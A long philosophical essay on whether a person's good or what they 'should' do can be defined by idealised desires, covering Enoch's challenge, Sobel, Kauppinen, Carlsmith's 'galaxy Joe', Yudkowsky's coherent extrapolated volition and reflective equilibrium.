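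Robinson thinks this would cause trouble now, not just at the end of the debate. If each of us already belongs to one of these future communities, we can't tell whether we really disagree with a neighbour, which is also a problem for Yudkowsky's theory. If we don't yet belong to any of them, it is unclear why their opinions should settle what we mean today. People with very different theories of water can still talk about the same thing, the stuff in rivers, so someone who thinks that nothing can burn underwater is wrong about water, since magnesium can. Robinson doubts that anything outside our opinions fixes the meaning of "right" so firmly.

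Robinson's own view is that people can disagree even when they apply a moral word by different standards. Suppose one doctor thinks euthanasia is always wrong because human life is sacrosanct, and another thinks it is often right because it respects a patient's choice and ends suffering. They may have different concepts of what is right, but each wants their own concept to guide what they praise, forbid and do. Robinson calls this a quasi-disagreement. Like the two sisters' disagreement in attitude about the nursing home, it doesn't give the doctors a common property to be right or wrong about.

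### Keeping what people already think

Yudkowsky's supporters count Jackson's moral functionalism among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition. Both theories start with the judgements people make now, let arguments revise them, and take "right" to refer to something that fits the result. Yudkowsky begins with an individual mind, including concerns the person has never put into words. Jackson begins with opinions that people share and teach to their children, which gives him a better explanation of how two speakers can mean the same thing. But he can't use a concern that affects people's choices unless it shows up in how they use moral words.

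Both theories also treat preserving ordinary moral judgements as a test. A theory on which only paperclips had value would fail it. Our judgements needn't be reliable for the test to work, because even mistaken ones can be evidence of what we are talking about. A theory can also pass without preserving every judgement, as Yudkowsky's does despite rejecting the idea that there are universally persuasive moral arguments.

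Jackson and Pettit compare such changes to the splitting of the atom, after which people stopped believing that atoms were indivisible but went on talking about atoms. The philosopher J. L. Mackie took the opposite course in ethics. He insisted on commonplaces that set strict requirements for moral properties, and concluded that nothing meets those requirements. Jackson and Pettit point out that he then devoted the second part of the same book to moral questions, as if something came close enough to meeting them. This suggests that even Mackie found a less demanding use of moral words worth having, but it doesn't settle whether we can give up the thought that everyone has a reason to do what they should.

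Jackson himself suggests that a property is valuable if it is rational for us to desire it, and that this depends on such facts as whether our desires are stable and coherent, whether they converge, and what idealised versions of ourselves would want. Folk morality would then supply the role, and something like an ideal adviser's preferences would help determine what fills it. This connects the adviser to the ordinary meaning of "value", which a list of idealising conditions couldn't do alone. But Robinson expects people with deep moral disagreements to disagree about which desires are rational too, and nothing in the method guarantees that ordinary opinion will settle the disagreement.

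Even if ordinary opinion did settle the choice, it would fix only what our words refer to. Väyrynen (2021), in *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms*, discusses an example from Matti Eklund in which aliens introduce the word "thgir" for whatever property our word "right" picks out, but never use it to guide their behaviour. Human intuitions would constrain what the aliens could truly call thgir. If keeping a lost wallet is wrong, an alien who called it thgir would be mistaken, and we could correct her. She might then learn every commonplace in folk morality, including that people tend to do what they believe is right, and still regard "returning the wallet is thgir" as no more relevant to what she does than the wallet's colour.

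## Why idealise at all

Jackson, Railton, Lewis and Smith all let the wishes of idealised people help to determine what is valuable. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked why they should consult idealised people at all, when actual people have wants too. His challenge applies to every theory on which an idealised person's responses make things valuable, right or worth doing.

Enoch starts from an ordinary kind of idealising. If you use a watch to find out the time, you might charge the battery and clean the mechanism. There is a fact about what time it is, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. Enoch calls this the natural answer to why we idealise.

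Now suppose that your watch determined what time it was. If the battery ran out at four, it would stay four o'clock, and you would have no reason of this kind to charge it. Enoch thinks defenders of the constitutive reading are in the same position. They can't justify consulting Lonnie's informed self by saying that he is better at detecting Lonnie's good, since that justification requires the tracking reading.

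The whole argument has five steps:

1. We normally idealise a response to make it a more reliable guide to a fact that doesn't depend on the response.
2. On the constitutive reading, there is no such fact about value.
3. Defenders of that reading therefore need some other reason to idealise.
4. The other reasons they might give either fail or bring back independent facts about value.
5. So the idealising conditions are ad hoc, and seem to be there only because they give acceptable results.

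Enoch defends the fourth step by going through the possible reasons for idealising one at a time and challenging his opponents to find another. The simplest reason is that idealising gives better verdicts than actual wants do in cases like the trapped man's. Enoch replies that a theory needs more than correct verdicts, because many different theories could give the same ones. We could, for instance, define Lonnie's good as whatever appears on a certain list and then write the right things on the list.

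Enoch concedes that if the reasons for connecting value with wants were neutral between actual and improved wants, the better verdicts that improved wants give would be reason enough to prefer them. But he thinks these reasons favour actual wants. Railton says that a person's good must engage her, and Bernard Williams says that her reasons must be able to explain what she does. Enoch takes both claims to be about people as they are. He suspects that nobody would idealise if actual wants gave the right answers.

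He objects to the motive for choosing the conditions, not to any circularity in the definition. He grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised definitions give the right verdicts. But a theorist's opinions about what is good can guide her choice of conditions even if "good" doesn't appear in them, as in the decision to consult the calm kidney donor and not the frightened one.

Sobel finds it hard to believe that anyone chose full information as the standard to get particular answers, since critics complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. That is a good reply to the charge of deliberate rigging. But a theorist could still have generalised to all cases from a few easy ones, such as the thirsty man with the poisoned drink.

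### Correcting for error

David Lewis suggested that idealising only extends something we already do. A woman unsure whether she wants to live by the sea might imagine the damp, the storms and the empty streets in January, and she will then trust her preference more. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps without noticing, that a fuller picture helps them detect a value that is already there. Even if they are wrong, the assumption explains what they do. A theorist who rejects the assumption can't appeal to the practice without finding another reason for it.

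Some defenders of idealisation answer Enoch with an analogy to colour. Someone who thinks that a car's colour depends on how it looks in daylight can explain why she chose daylight without mentioning the car's true colour. She can say that we can tell more surfaces apart in daylight, and that different people sort them in much the same way. So when we talk about colour, we may be assuming only that things can look different from how they are. If we assume no more than that when we talk about value, Enoch was wrong to think that such talk rests on a belief in independent value.

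The analogy shows that a theorist can consistently make value depend on our responses and still discount some of them, but not which ones she should discount. Daylight is a sensible choice because of what we use colour words for. To defend full information in the same way, she would have to say what we use "good" for and why that makes full information a sensible choice.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that a key aim of idealising is to capture the fact that we can question what we should value and get the answer wrong. But almost any hypothetical condition would allow for that. If my good were whatever I would want after a week without sleep, I could easily be mistaken about it now.

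Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, draws a more specific purpose for idealising from David Hume and Adam Smith. If we act on our first reactions, we get into trouble by our own standards. We quarrel with our neighbours, ruin our health and choose garish wallpaper. So we learn to discount some reactions and rely on others, and the ideal point of view is the one that most reliably keeps us out of a given kind of trouble. For conflicts between people, Kauppinen tentatively suggests an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. An experienced and unprejudiced critic helps us avoid boredom, and an adviser who looks ahead helps us get what we want for ourselves. This explanation of why we idealise doesn't require an independent fact about value.

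This answers Enoch, but it justifies only as much idealising as avoiding the trouble requires. To choose wallpaper that I won't hate in a year, I need to see a sample on the wall for a week, not have complete knowledge of the universe. The answer also starts from outcomes that people want to avoid, so a tyrant whose temper never causes him any trouble would have no reason of his own to consult the impartial spectator. Kauppinen could reply that moral evaluation has a function for the whole community, whatever one tyrant wants. That would explain why the community uses the spectator's standard, though the tyrant could still ask why he should use it.

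Enoch allows that a revisionary theory, which offers a replacement for the ordinary idea of value, can more easily justify its idealising. Sobel points out that this considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all presented their theories as revisions. But they then have to persuade people that the replacement is close enough to the ordinary idea.

### Wanting a thing as it really is

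Sobel thinks Enoch has missed the best reason to idealise. If my good depends on whether I want something, it must matter whether I want that thing or only what I mistakenly imagine it to be. A man might long for a job he pictures as adventurous when it consists mostly of filling in forms. In one sense he wants the job, but the job as it really is does not attract him. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, wrote that we should consult what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Sobel thinks information helps provide that forecast.

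Suppose a company wants to know which flavour of ice cream you like best. The testers clean your palate between samples, make sure you are equally hungry each time and change the order, in case the toothpaste you used that morning spoils the first taste. They can do all this without knowing which flavour will win. They are trying to get right what each flavour tastes like to you, which isn't a fact about value. Sobel argues that the same is true of an adviser who learns what a career or a marriage would be like.

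Sobel also denies that the concerns of Railton and Williams favour actual wants. A food that I would love, like the pineapple in his earlier example, suits me even if I don't want it now. Visitors who ask local people where to eat don't worry that the preferences they form as a result will be alien to them. But someone can feel alienated from a desire she actually has, such as a craving she despises. Sobel concludes that counting every actual want wouldn't secure the connection between a person and her good that Enoch says we need. Enoch didn't accept this defence. He begins his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing again that these philosophers tie normative facts to our responses but rarely count all our actual responses.

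Sobel's reply has two drawbacks. First, he accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't supply the perfect forecast, and he and Rosati had argued that no adviser could have one for every possible life. Second, the reply concerns only what is good for a person, and Kauppinen sees no prospect of extending it to moral or aesthetic value. An observer who knows exactly what it is like to be robbed may still need some other quality before we treat his reactions as settling whether robbery is wrong.

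Before the ice cream test began, you presumably already wanted a flavour you would enjoy, so the testers may only have told you how to get it. Sobel considers this objection and replies that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch demands a justification even for correcting mistakes about means. That answers Enoch, but other critics can still ask whether information should be allowed to change what a person wants for its own sake.

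### Idealising less

Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine her good, does require us to idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. We can develop this thought by considering what it is to value something. A father who values patience may shout at his children when he is tired, so to work out what he values, we already have to set aside some of what he does and feels. This kind of idealising needs no outside justification, because without it we wouldn't have found the attitude that subjectivists care about. Sharon Street's constructivism likewise starts from what a person already values. But this idealising stops once we know what the father values, and it gives us no reason to ask what he would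 value if he knew a great deal more.

Donald Hubin does not appeal to an idealised person. As Sobel describes his view, only a person's actual desires for things for their own sake have authority. If a man gets a promotion and is disappointed, his disappointment may be evidence that he never wanted promotion for its own sake, but it doesn't make that true. Robert Noggle instead gives priority to the desires with which a person more strongly identifies. Enoch replies that Hubin and Noggle face a challenge exactly like the one he put to idealisers, since they too must explain why some desires count and others don't.

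*Ideals From A Distance*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, defends idealising theories against charges including that of being ad hoc. Part of its defence is that idealisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problems critics blame on it. Enoch's remark about Hubin and Noggle supports the claim that it isn't necessary, but this only means that Hubin and Noggle need a justification too.

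Hubin gives a fairly good reason for idealising. If someone wants a thing only as a means to something else, and it won't bring that about, she has nothing to regret in giving it up. We can therefore ignore mistaken desires for means without overruling anything she cares about.

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024), Marko Jurjako makes idealisation a crucial part of working out what reasons a person has. Reitsma replies in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (2026) that a simpler subjectivism can do this too. He describes a traveller in a great hurry who takes the shortest road, not knowing that it is flooded and that the longer road would be quicker. The traveller reasoned perfectly well but took the wrong road, so how well he reasoned is a separate question from which road was advisable. His actual desire to arrive soon and the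 fact that the road was flooded are enough to explain why it was the wrong one.

Reitsma acknowledges a drawback of his simpler view, which is that justification ends with basic desires such as thirst or love for one's child, and no standard outside a person's desires can count against them. Many people think some things are worth caring about whether or not they happen to care about them. Reitsma argues that Jurjako doesn't adequately explain this thought away, but it isn't clear that Reitsma's own view, which has fewer resources, could do better.

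### Petrol and posterity

Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to make one with petrol, which he believes is gin. Everybody agrees that he has no good reason to drink it, and each of the replies to Enoch can explain why. Sobel can say that the man doesn't want the stuff in the bottle as it really is. Kauppinen can say that drinking it would lead to trouble by the man's own standards. Hubin and Reitsma need only point out that drinking petrol is not a way of getting what he wants. None of these explanations requires imagining a fully informed version of him, although doing so does no harm.

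The second case is harder. Ruth is a poet who wants people to read her poems after she is dead. She doesn't want this for money or praise. She knows she won't be there, that her readers will be strangers who misunderstand half of what she wrote, and that the last copy will eventually be lost. None of this bothers her. But if she spent several weeks picturing these facts in detail, as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy might require, the desire would fade and never return. Is it good for Ruth that people read her poems?

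On a theory like Brandt's, it isn't, because the desire wouldn't survive. Sobel's reply would support that verdict if Ruth had been imagining herself at the back of the room while someone read her poems aloud, because then she would have wanted something that can't happen. But if she never made that mistake, she isn't missing an accurate impression of how being read after her death would feel, because it won't feel like anything to her. Velleman's objection to Brandt also applies, since the desire might have grown stronger if she had spent those weeks picturing one reader, two hundred years from now, moved to tears. Sobel would need a reason beyond his ice cream test to say that the gloomy weeks gave her the truer grasp of what she wanted.

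His reply is more convincing when the person would experience what she wants. A woman may know every fact about working alone in a lighthouse and still have no idea what the tenth week is like. If a vivid impression of it ended her wish to go, it would be natural to say she had not understood what she wanted, even though all her beliefs were true.

Kauppinen's reply gives even less support for correcting Ruth. Her desire causes her no trouble, and she might be miserable without it. The colour analogy doesn't help either, because people agree about which light to judge a car's colour in, but not about whether to trust Ruth before or after the exercise. If we idealise only to discover what she values, we will probably conclude that she values being read. She has organised her working life around it, so it seems more accurate to say the exercise would make her stop valuing it than to say it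 would show she never did.

On Hubin's view, Ruth's desire for readers counts because she wants them for their own sake and isn't mistaken about anything. Many people will find this more respectful of Ruth than Brandt's answer. But the same reasoning applies to the man in the Arbital example who wants revenge on a rival family. If he wants revenge for its own sake and has no false beliefs about it, his desire counts too, even if one long conversation would have ended it.

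## Which idealisation, and who chooses it

Ruth's wish for readers might fade or grow stronger, depending on what we ask her to imagine. If the wishes of an improved Ruth determine what is good for the actual Ruth, something has to determine which of these imaginative exercises counts as the improvement.

We wouldn't have this problem if Ruth were like a machine with its goal written in one place. Carlsmith imagines such a machine, which maximises paperclips. Its programmers could make it more intelligent and better informed, and check at every stage that the written goal hadn't changed. But anyone who could read that goal would already know what was valuable for the machine, so there would be no need to idealise it. Carlsmith doubts that people contain anything like a written goal. Their desires, habits and principles form a tangle, and the hope is that idealising will turn it into definite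 values. We can't require the process to leave those values unchanged, because they don't exist until it has finished.

Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* considers three ways to pick out the right idealisation process. We could describe it without mentioning the person's attitudes, for instance by requiring full information for everybody. We could also let the person's present attitudes determine it, or the attitudes they would have after idealisation. He thinks each option has problems.

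### Full information for everybody

Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive process that we can describe without consulting the person. It corrects mistakes about means, such as taking petrol for gin, but much less information would do that. His better reason is that it gives us a place to stop. If there are no independent values to discover, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn, so she can't put off a decision on the grounds that she might find something out.

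She may still be unable to decide. Anyone who holds that we can't work out from facts what to want for its own sake has to hold that this is true even when we have all the facts. A father might know exactly how much his daughter would gain from a better school, and how much the same money would do for a stranger's child, and still not know how much more weight to give his daughter.

A being who knew everything might also be very unlike us. Carlsmith guesses that it would need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls the being he would grow into "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his favourite world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand, and can only compare it to happiness or abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith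 could instead create a field of happy puppies, which he does understand, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

If Carlsmith had gone through the idealisation process, he would agree with its result. But he would also agree if the process had gone wrong and produced an alien that happened to start from his brain. On the constitutive reading, we can't say that galaxy Joe detects value better than an alien would, so we need some other difference between them. It can't be his knowledge, because an alien could know everything too.

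Yudkowsky discusses a similar case for CEV, in which there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. That is a sensible way to treat advice that may or may not be good, but it doesn't help with a definition, because we wanted to use the definition to find out whether cheesecake is valuable.

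Carlsmith also asks whether, before having an old dog put down, you should consult a galaxy-sized mind that had grown out of the dog. Most of us wouldn't. People seem to differ from dogs because they already want to understand more, and often defer to better-informed versions of themselves. But this reply defends full information by appealing to what people want.

Full information may not settle what someone ends up wanting. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. If you had spent those years with somebody else, you might have come to Seneca later and found him cold. Both routes could eventually cover everything there is to read and experience but lead you to different values, because what you learnt early affected how you took what came later. The commenter Marcello raised the same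 worry about *The Meaning of Right*.

Some proposals describe the process in more detail by having many copies of the person argue, trade and vote. But the copies need rules, and majority voting may produce a different result from a system in which every copy has a veto. If the theorist picks a rule because it seems fair or wise, the theorist's own values help determine what is good for someone else.

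### Letting the person choose now

Yudkowsky remarks that anyone could use the word "extrapolating" for a process that replaces a man called Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves, but he thinks Fred would object. A natural response is to give Fred's objection some weight, and so to choose the process according to people's present wishes about how they themselves change.

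People may not have a single set of such wishes, though. Take a trainee priest who wants to follow every argument wherever it leads, but also wants to protect his faith from clever people. We hoped that idealising would resolve conflicts between his wishes, but this conflict is about how to idealise. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it by the best procedure. A defender could reply that the priest is already unknowingly committed to some way of resolving the conflict, and that we only have to work out what it is. No doubt there is a fact about what he would do in each possible situation, but if he would protect his faith after a good breakfast and follow the arguments after a bad one, we need a reason to call one of these his considered view and the other a lapse.

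It is also unclear why wishes about how to change should have priority. The woman who wants her colleague to fail, and wishes that she didn't, would presumably choose a process that removed her spite. Carlsmith points out that her spite and her wish to lose it are both just desires, and asks why the one about her other desires should win. We might say that it speaks for her as a person. But if a man's strict upbringing had left him wishing that he didn't love music, many of us would side with his love of music. If so, we are siding with whichever desire we think is better, rather than following a rule that higher-order wishes win, and a non-circular definition of "should" can't rely on that judgement.

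Babies have no wishes about how to develop. Yudkowsky notes that the idea of infants being destined to become adults comes from genes and parents, not from the mind of a six-month-old. If we gave a baby more knowledge and consulted only what was already in its mind, we might get a super-infant instead of an adult. He thinks it would be a mistake to follow the philosophical argument that far, but allows that a later civilisation might disagree.

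If present wishes select the process, nobody can be mistaken about which process to use, yet people seem able to make this mistake. A man who has resolved never to read criticism of his political movement would stay ignorant for life under the process he prefers. A curious woman might choose to look at a pattern of pixels that would rewrite her values. We want to tell them that they would choose differently if they knew more.

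People also judge a process by its results. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV mechanism, look at its result before using it, and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. Perhaps they ought to accept the result, or perhaps distrust the mechanism. Since they still have to decide which, their earlier approval of the process did not settle the matter.

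### Letting the improved person choose

We could allow for mistakes about the process by defining the right process as the one a person would choose after idealisation, but then we have to say which idealisation. If we say "the right one", the definition is circular and we can't begin to apply it. Yudkowsky makes this point with an invented word, saying that you can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier.

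We could define what is valuable for Carlsmith as whatever he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years, and another ten copies spent a thousand years checking each step. But this doesn't explain why we should choose those numbers rather than a hundred copies and a billion years. The checkers may also make mistakes that other checkers would notice. If every process has ten steps, and every step needs its own process of checking, the third round alone takes a thousand checks, and nobody has checked those. A person with a decision to make can stop when further checking isn't worth the trouble, because she is looking for an answer that already exists. Under this definition, however, the output of the process makes an answer correct, so a longer process might have made a different answer correct wherever we stop.

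We could end the regress by requiring only that the process be self-ratifying, meaning that the person it produces approves of it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is too easy to meet.

Marta has inherited some money. She could pay her nephew's college fees, which would do her family 10 units of good, or fund a clinic abroad, which would do strangers 15 units of good. She could also buy a machine that would make a thousand paperclips. She can't decide how much weight to give her family, so she considers three procedures. "Family first" means a year with her relatives' letters and diaries, then a year with the life stories of people who need the clinic. "Strangers first" means the same reading in the opposite order. "Flashing patterns" means an hour in front of a screen. Multiplying the units of good by the weights that each procedure would give her, we get these values:

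| Procedure | Weight on family | Weight on strangers | Value of fees | Value of clinic | Value of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Strangers first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Flashing patterns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three procedures are self-ratifying, meaning that each resulting Marta would want the original Marta to go through the procedure that produced her. Each judges the procedures by where the money ends up. The family-first Marta's own procedure leads to the fees, which she values at 8. The strangers-first procedure leads to the clinic, which she values at 3, and watching the patterns leads to paperclips, which she doesn't value at all. The strangers-first Marta prefers her own procedure by 10.5 to 3, and the Marta who watched the patterns prefers hers by a thousand to nothing.

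This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Anyone who judges procedures by their results will usually favour one that produces people with her own values. Requiring self-ratification would exclude a procedure that left Marta loathing it, but a competent brainwasher would make sure she approved of the procedure.

Suppose we also require the original Marta's approval. She doesn't want to go near the screen, which rules out the flashing patterns, but she is happy to read the letters and life stories in either order. Both programmes of reading therefore still pass both tests, even though one would lead her to pay the fees and the other to fund the clinic.

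Marta might try to break the tie with her present values. The fees and the clinic come out equal if she gives her family a weight of 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. Above that weight, she would prefer the procedure that leads to the fees. But she would put the weight at 0.7 after Sunday lunch with her nephew and at 0.4 after the evening news. If she had a settled weight, she could have used it from the start and would not have needed the letters.

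She could instead average the two results. Her family would then get a weight of 0.55, and the clinic would win by 6.75 to 5.5. But if she would accept ten reading orders, and seven would lead to a weight of 0.8 and three to a weight of 0.3, the average would be 0.65 and the fees would win by 6.5 to 5.25. Her approval of the reading doesn't settle whether to count ten orders or two kinds of order, which is another question about procedure.

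One defender of CEV suggests moving more cautiously. You list the changes you could make to yourself and start with those that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep. You then continue slowly, perhaps giving a copy of yourself a veto. This would keep Marta away from the screen. But each letter or life story is a small step that she would accept, and such steps can lead her to either result. If the copy with the veto stays as Marta is now, the outcome again depends on her present, divided wishes. A copy that reads everything she reads will probably approve of whichever result she reaches.

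### "The people we wished we were"

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on both present and improved wishes. Yudkowsky describes it as what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. He adds that the AI should extrapolate our wishes as we wish. Knowing more and thinking faster apply to everybody, whatever they want, whereas "the people we wished we were" seems to refer to our present wishes. But he also says that we may want things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more, so the wishes guiding the extrapolation can change along the way.

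Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learnt that celestial beings are a myth, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. So the murder isn't part of Fred's extrapolated volition. Fred's present hope sets the direction of the extrapolation, and the improved Fred endorses the result.

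This combination avoids the plain circle of asking what Fred would count as wisdom if he were wiser, which isn't a useful question. Fred can instead ask what he would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then use the answer in the next round. Yudkowsky says such rounds can reach a steady state, in which another round would change nothing. The steady state is self-ratifying, but it also has some connection to what Fred accepts now.

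The wording doesn't explain why Fred's hope should outrank his hatred. If Fred despised his own squeamishness and wished he could hate wholeheartedly, becoming more the person he wished he was might make him more willing to kill. Arbital concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self get to control the others. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be kinder, but admits he could be wrong.

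The wording also allows for more than one steady state, and Marta's two programmes of reading might lead to different ones. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions could lead to different results, each the best by its own standard, and says he doesn't mind as long as the future is a nice place to live. Elsewhere he says that in that case the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide between them. That may be good advice for an AI, but a definition that left Marta's options open wouldn't tell her what she should do. Choosing the nicer result would mean relying on another normative word.

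Someone also has to choose where the process starts. In the 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He would let the programmers try perhaps three starting points if the earlier ones failed, but would call it gerrymandering to search for one that especially suited them. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that CEV lacks a theory of what is capable of becoming wise. The programmers would need something like that theory to tell a good starting point from a bad one. A philosopher who used the same wording to define "should" would need it too, because defending a starting point by saying that people should start there would be circular.

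### Convergence, vagueness and choice

The choice of procedure might not matter if Marta would end up with the same weights whatever order she read in. We could then keep the definition without singling out one procedure, by saying that she should do whatever those weights favour. However, we would still have to exclude the flashing patterns, because someone could design patterns that would give her almost any weights. We could exclude them by requiring Marta's present approval, which we can describe without normative words, but the same requirement would let the man in the political movement stay ignorant.

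Agreement might not be enough either. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. All the galaxy Joes would then agree, and on the constitutive reading they couldn't be wrong about what was valuable for him, even if the idea had seemed horrible to him beforehand.

Nobody has gone through any of these procedures, so we have little evidence about how far they would converge. Arbital suggests that an apparent failure to converge can count against the method. If our method of extrapolation found no coherent sense in which people would want to escape a machine about to turn them into paperclips, we should suspect that we had chosen a silly method. That is surely right, but it means using our present judgements about outcomes to test the procedure, when we had hoped that the procedure would tell us which judgements were correct.

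Another reply is to accept that the procedures may disagree and compare "should" to "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, we could say that Marta should do what every acceptable procedure would lead her to favour, and shouldn't do what none of them would. She shouldn't buy the paperclip machine, then, but there is no answer to whether she should pay the fees or fund the clinic.

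This rescues a definition of "should", but the definition leaves some questions unanswered, and its usefulness depends on which ones. Borderline cases of baldness seldom matter, because a few hairs make little difference. But here the definition leaves open the question Marta most wanted to answer, and her money would go to a different continent under each of the two results.

A plan to help people can work despite such gaps. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to let him pick his own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. But this wouldn't help Marta, who is asking what to pick.

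Carlsmith concludes that people in her position partly have to decide which of their hypothetical selves to heed. He thinks that even someone in ideal conditions would face such a decision. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do with full information, and that you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do. But you would try to do what you should, so you have to ask again what that is, and you can stop only by choosing. Carlsmith notes that an account based on desires needn't have this problem, since a desire can arise without your choosing it. However, someone with conflicting desires would still have to settle the conflict.

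Carlsmith would therefore treat idealised selves as advisers without final authority. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it.

According to a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, Marta has nothing to lose by following some procedure only if her values are still unsettled. In that case, if all the procedures converge, she gets the right answer, and if they don't, no answer is better than another. But if she were already convinced that strangers matter as much as her nephew, she might lose something she now thinks worth fighting for by following the family-first reading.

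Carlsmith ends by giving up the hope that idealisation could supply a privileged standard of value, and with it this way of defining "should". He still thinks that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can decide how far to trust various hypothetical selves. He thinks that choices which create a person's values are in a sense infallible, because there is no earlier standard for them to violate. Yet he admits that choosing between the puppies and galaxy Joe's world feels like something he could get badly wrong. Marta might fund the clinic and then wonder whether she had made a mistake, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a worked-out account of what she would be wondering about.

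## Reflective equilibrium as a method and as a standard

If Marta funded the clinic and then wondered whether that was a mistake, a moral philosopher would probably tell her to compare her judgement about the clinic with her judgements about other cases. She could look for general principles that fit them all, and revise the judgements or the principles until they agreed. Philosophers call this agreement reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the procedure for reaching it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

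Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), although he was writing about logic. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. For example, I have woken up every morning so far, so the rule "whatever has always happened will go on happening" permits me to infer that I will never die. I reject that inference, so I have to change the rule. Goodman admitted that justifying rules and inferences by each other was circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

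John Rawls had already proposed something similar for ethics in 1951, when he suggested testing moral principles against the considered judgements of competent people. He also worried about circularity, so he excluded judgements reached by consciously applying a principle. If a utilitarian judges an act right because she calculated that it produces the most happiness, her judgement can't support utilitarianism. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave reflective equilibrium its name and stressed that we may revise our judgements to fit a principle as well as the other way round.

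### The pond and the suit

Giovanni makes three judgements:

1. It would be wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save the expensive suit he is wearing.
2. It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to a charity that would save a child abroad.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

The three judgements can't all be true. Giovanni can restore consistency by giving up any one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. He could consider how confident he is in each. At most two can be true, so his probabilities for the three can't add up to more than 2. If he is 95 per cent sure of the first and 90 per cent sure of the second, he can be at most 15 per cent sure of the third. But he could also coherently be 95 per cent sure of the first, 90 per cent sure of the third and at most 15 per cent sure of the second, which would support the opposite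 conclusion about the suit.

Principles don't settle the matter either. Peter Singer, who made the drowning child example famous, argued that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. If Giovanni accepts this principle, he can keep his first and third judgements but has to give up the second and send the money abroad. If he instead accepts that we must rescue people in danger nearby but may otherwise spend our money as we like, he can keep the first two and give up the third. Either way he reaches what Rawls and Norman Daniels call a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person finds principles that match his initial judgements with only minor changes.

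Daniels (1979) argued for a wide equilibrium, which must also include background theories, such as theories of human psychology or of what morality is for. Giovanni would consider many rival principles and the arguments for and against each. He might imagine that he could save a child on another continent by pressing a button that would set fire to his suit. If he thinks he would have to press it, nearness can't be what matters. But Singer's principle applies again after he has given away the price of one suit, and may go on applying until he has given up his holidays and his daughter's piano lessons. He may be unable to believe that morality demands this. He could also read psychological research on why people care more about a victim they can see, which might make him trust his second judgement less.

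Daniels adds that background theories must have some support of their own. If Giovanni defends the nearness principle with a theory that people owe more to their own communities, but believes the theory only because it lets him buy the suit, he is counting his second judgement twice.

### Finding the truth or making it

Suppose Giovanni does all this and concludes that he should give the money away. If reflective equilibrium is only a method, his conclusion may be well supported and still be false, like a careful detective's. David Brink, for example, combines the method with moral realism and treats its results as evidence of objective moral truth. But we could instead treat reflective equilibrium as a standard, so that reaching it makes the conclusion true. This is the difference between the tracking and constitutive readings again, and only the standard gives us a reconstruction of "should":

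Giovanni should do X if and only if, and because, he would judge that he should do X in wide reflective equilibrium.

The second "should" is in a protective embedding, so the definition need not be inferentially circular. But like the definition of "right" in terms of an ideal judge's verdicts, it doesn't explain what Giovanni would be thinking when he made the judgement.

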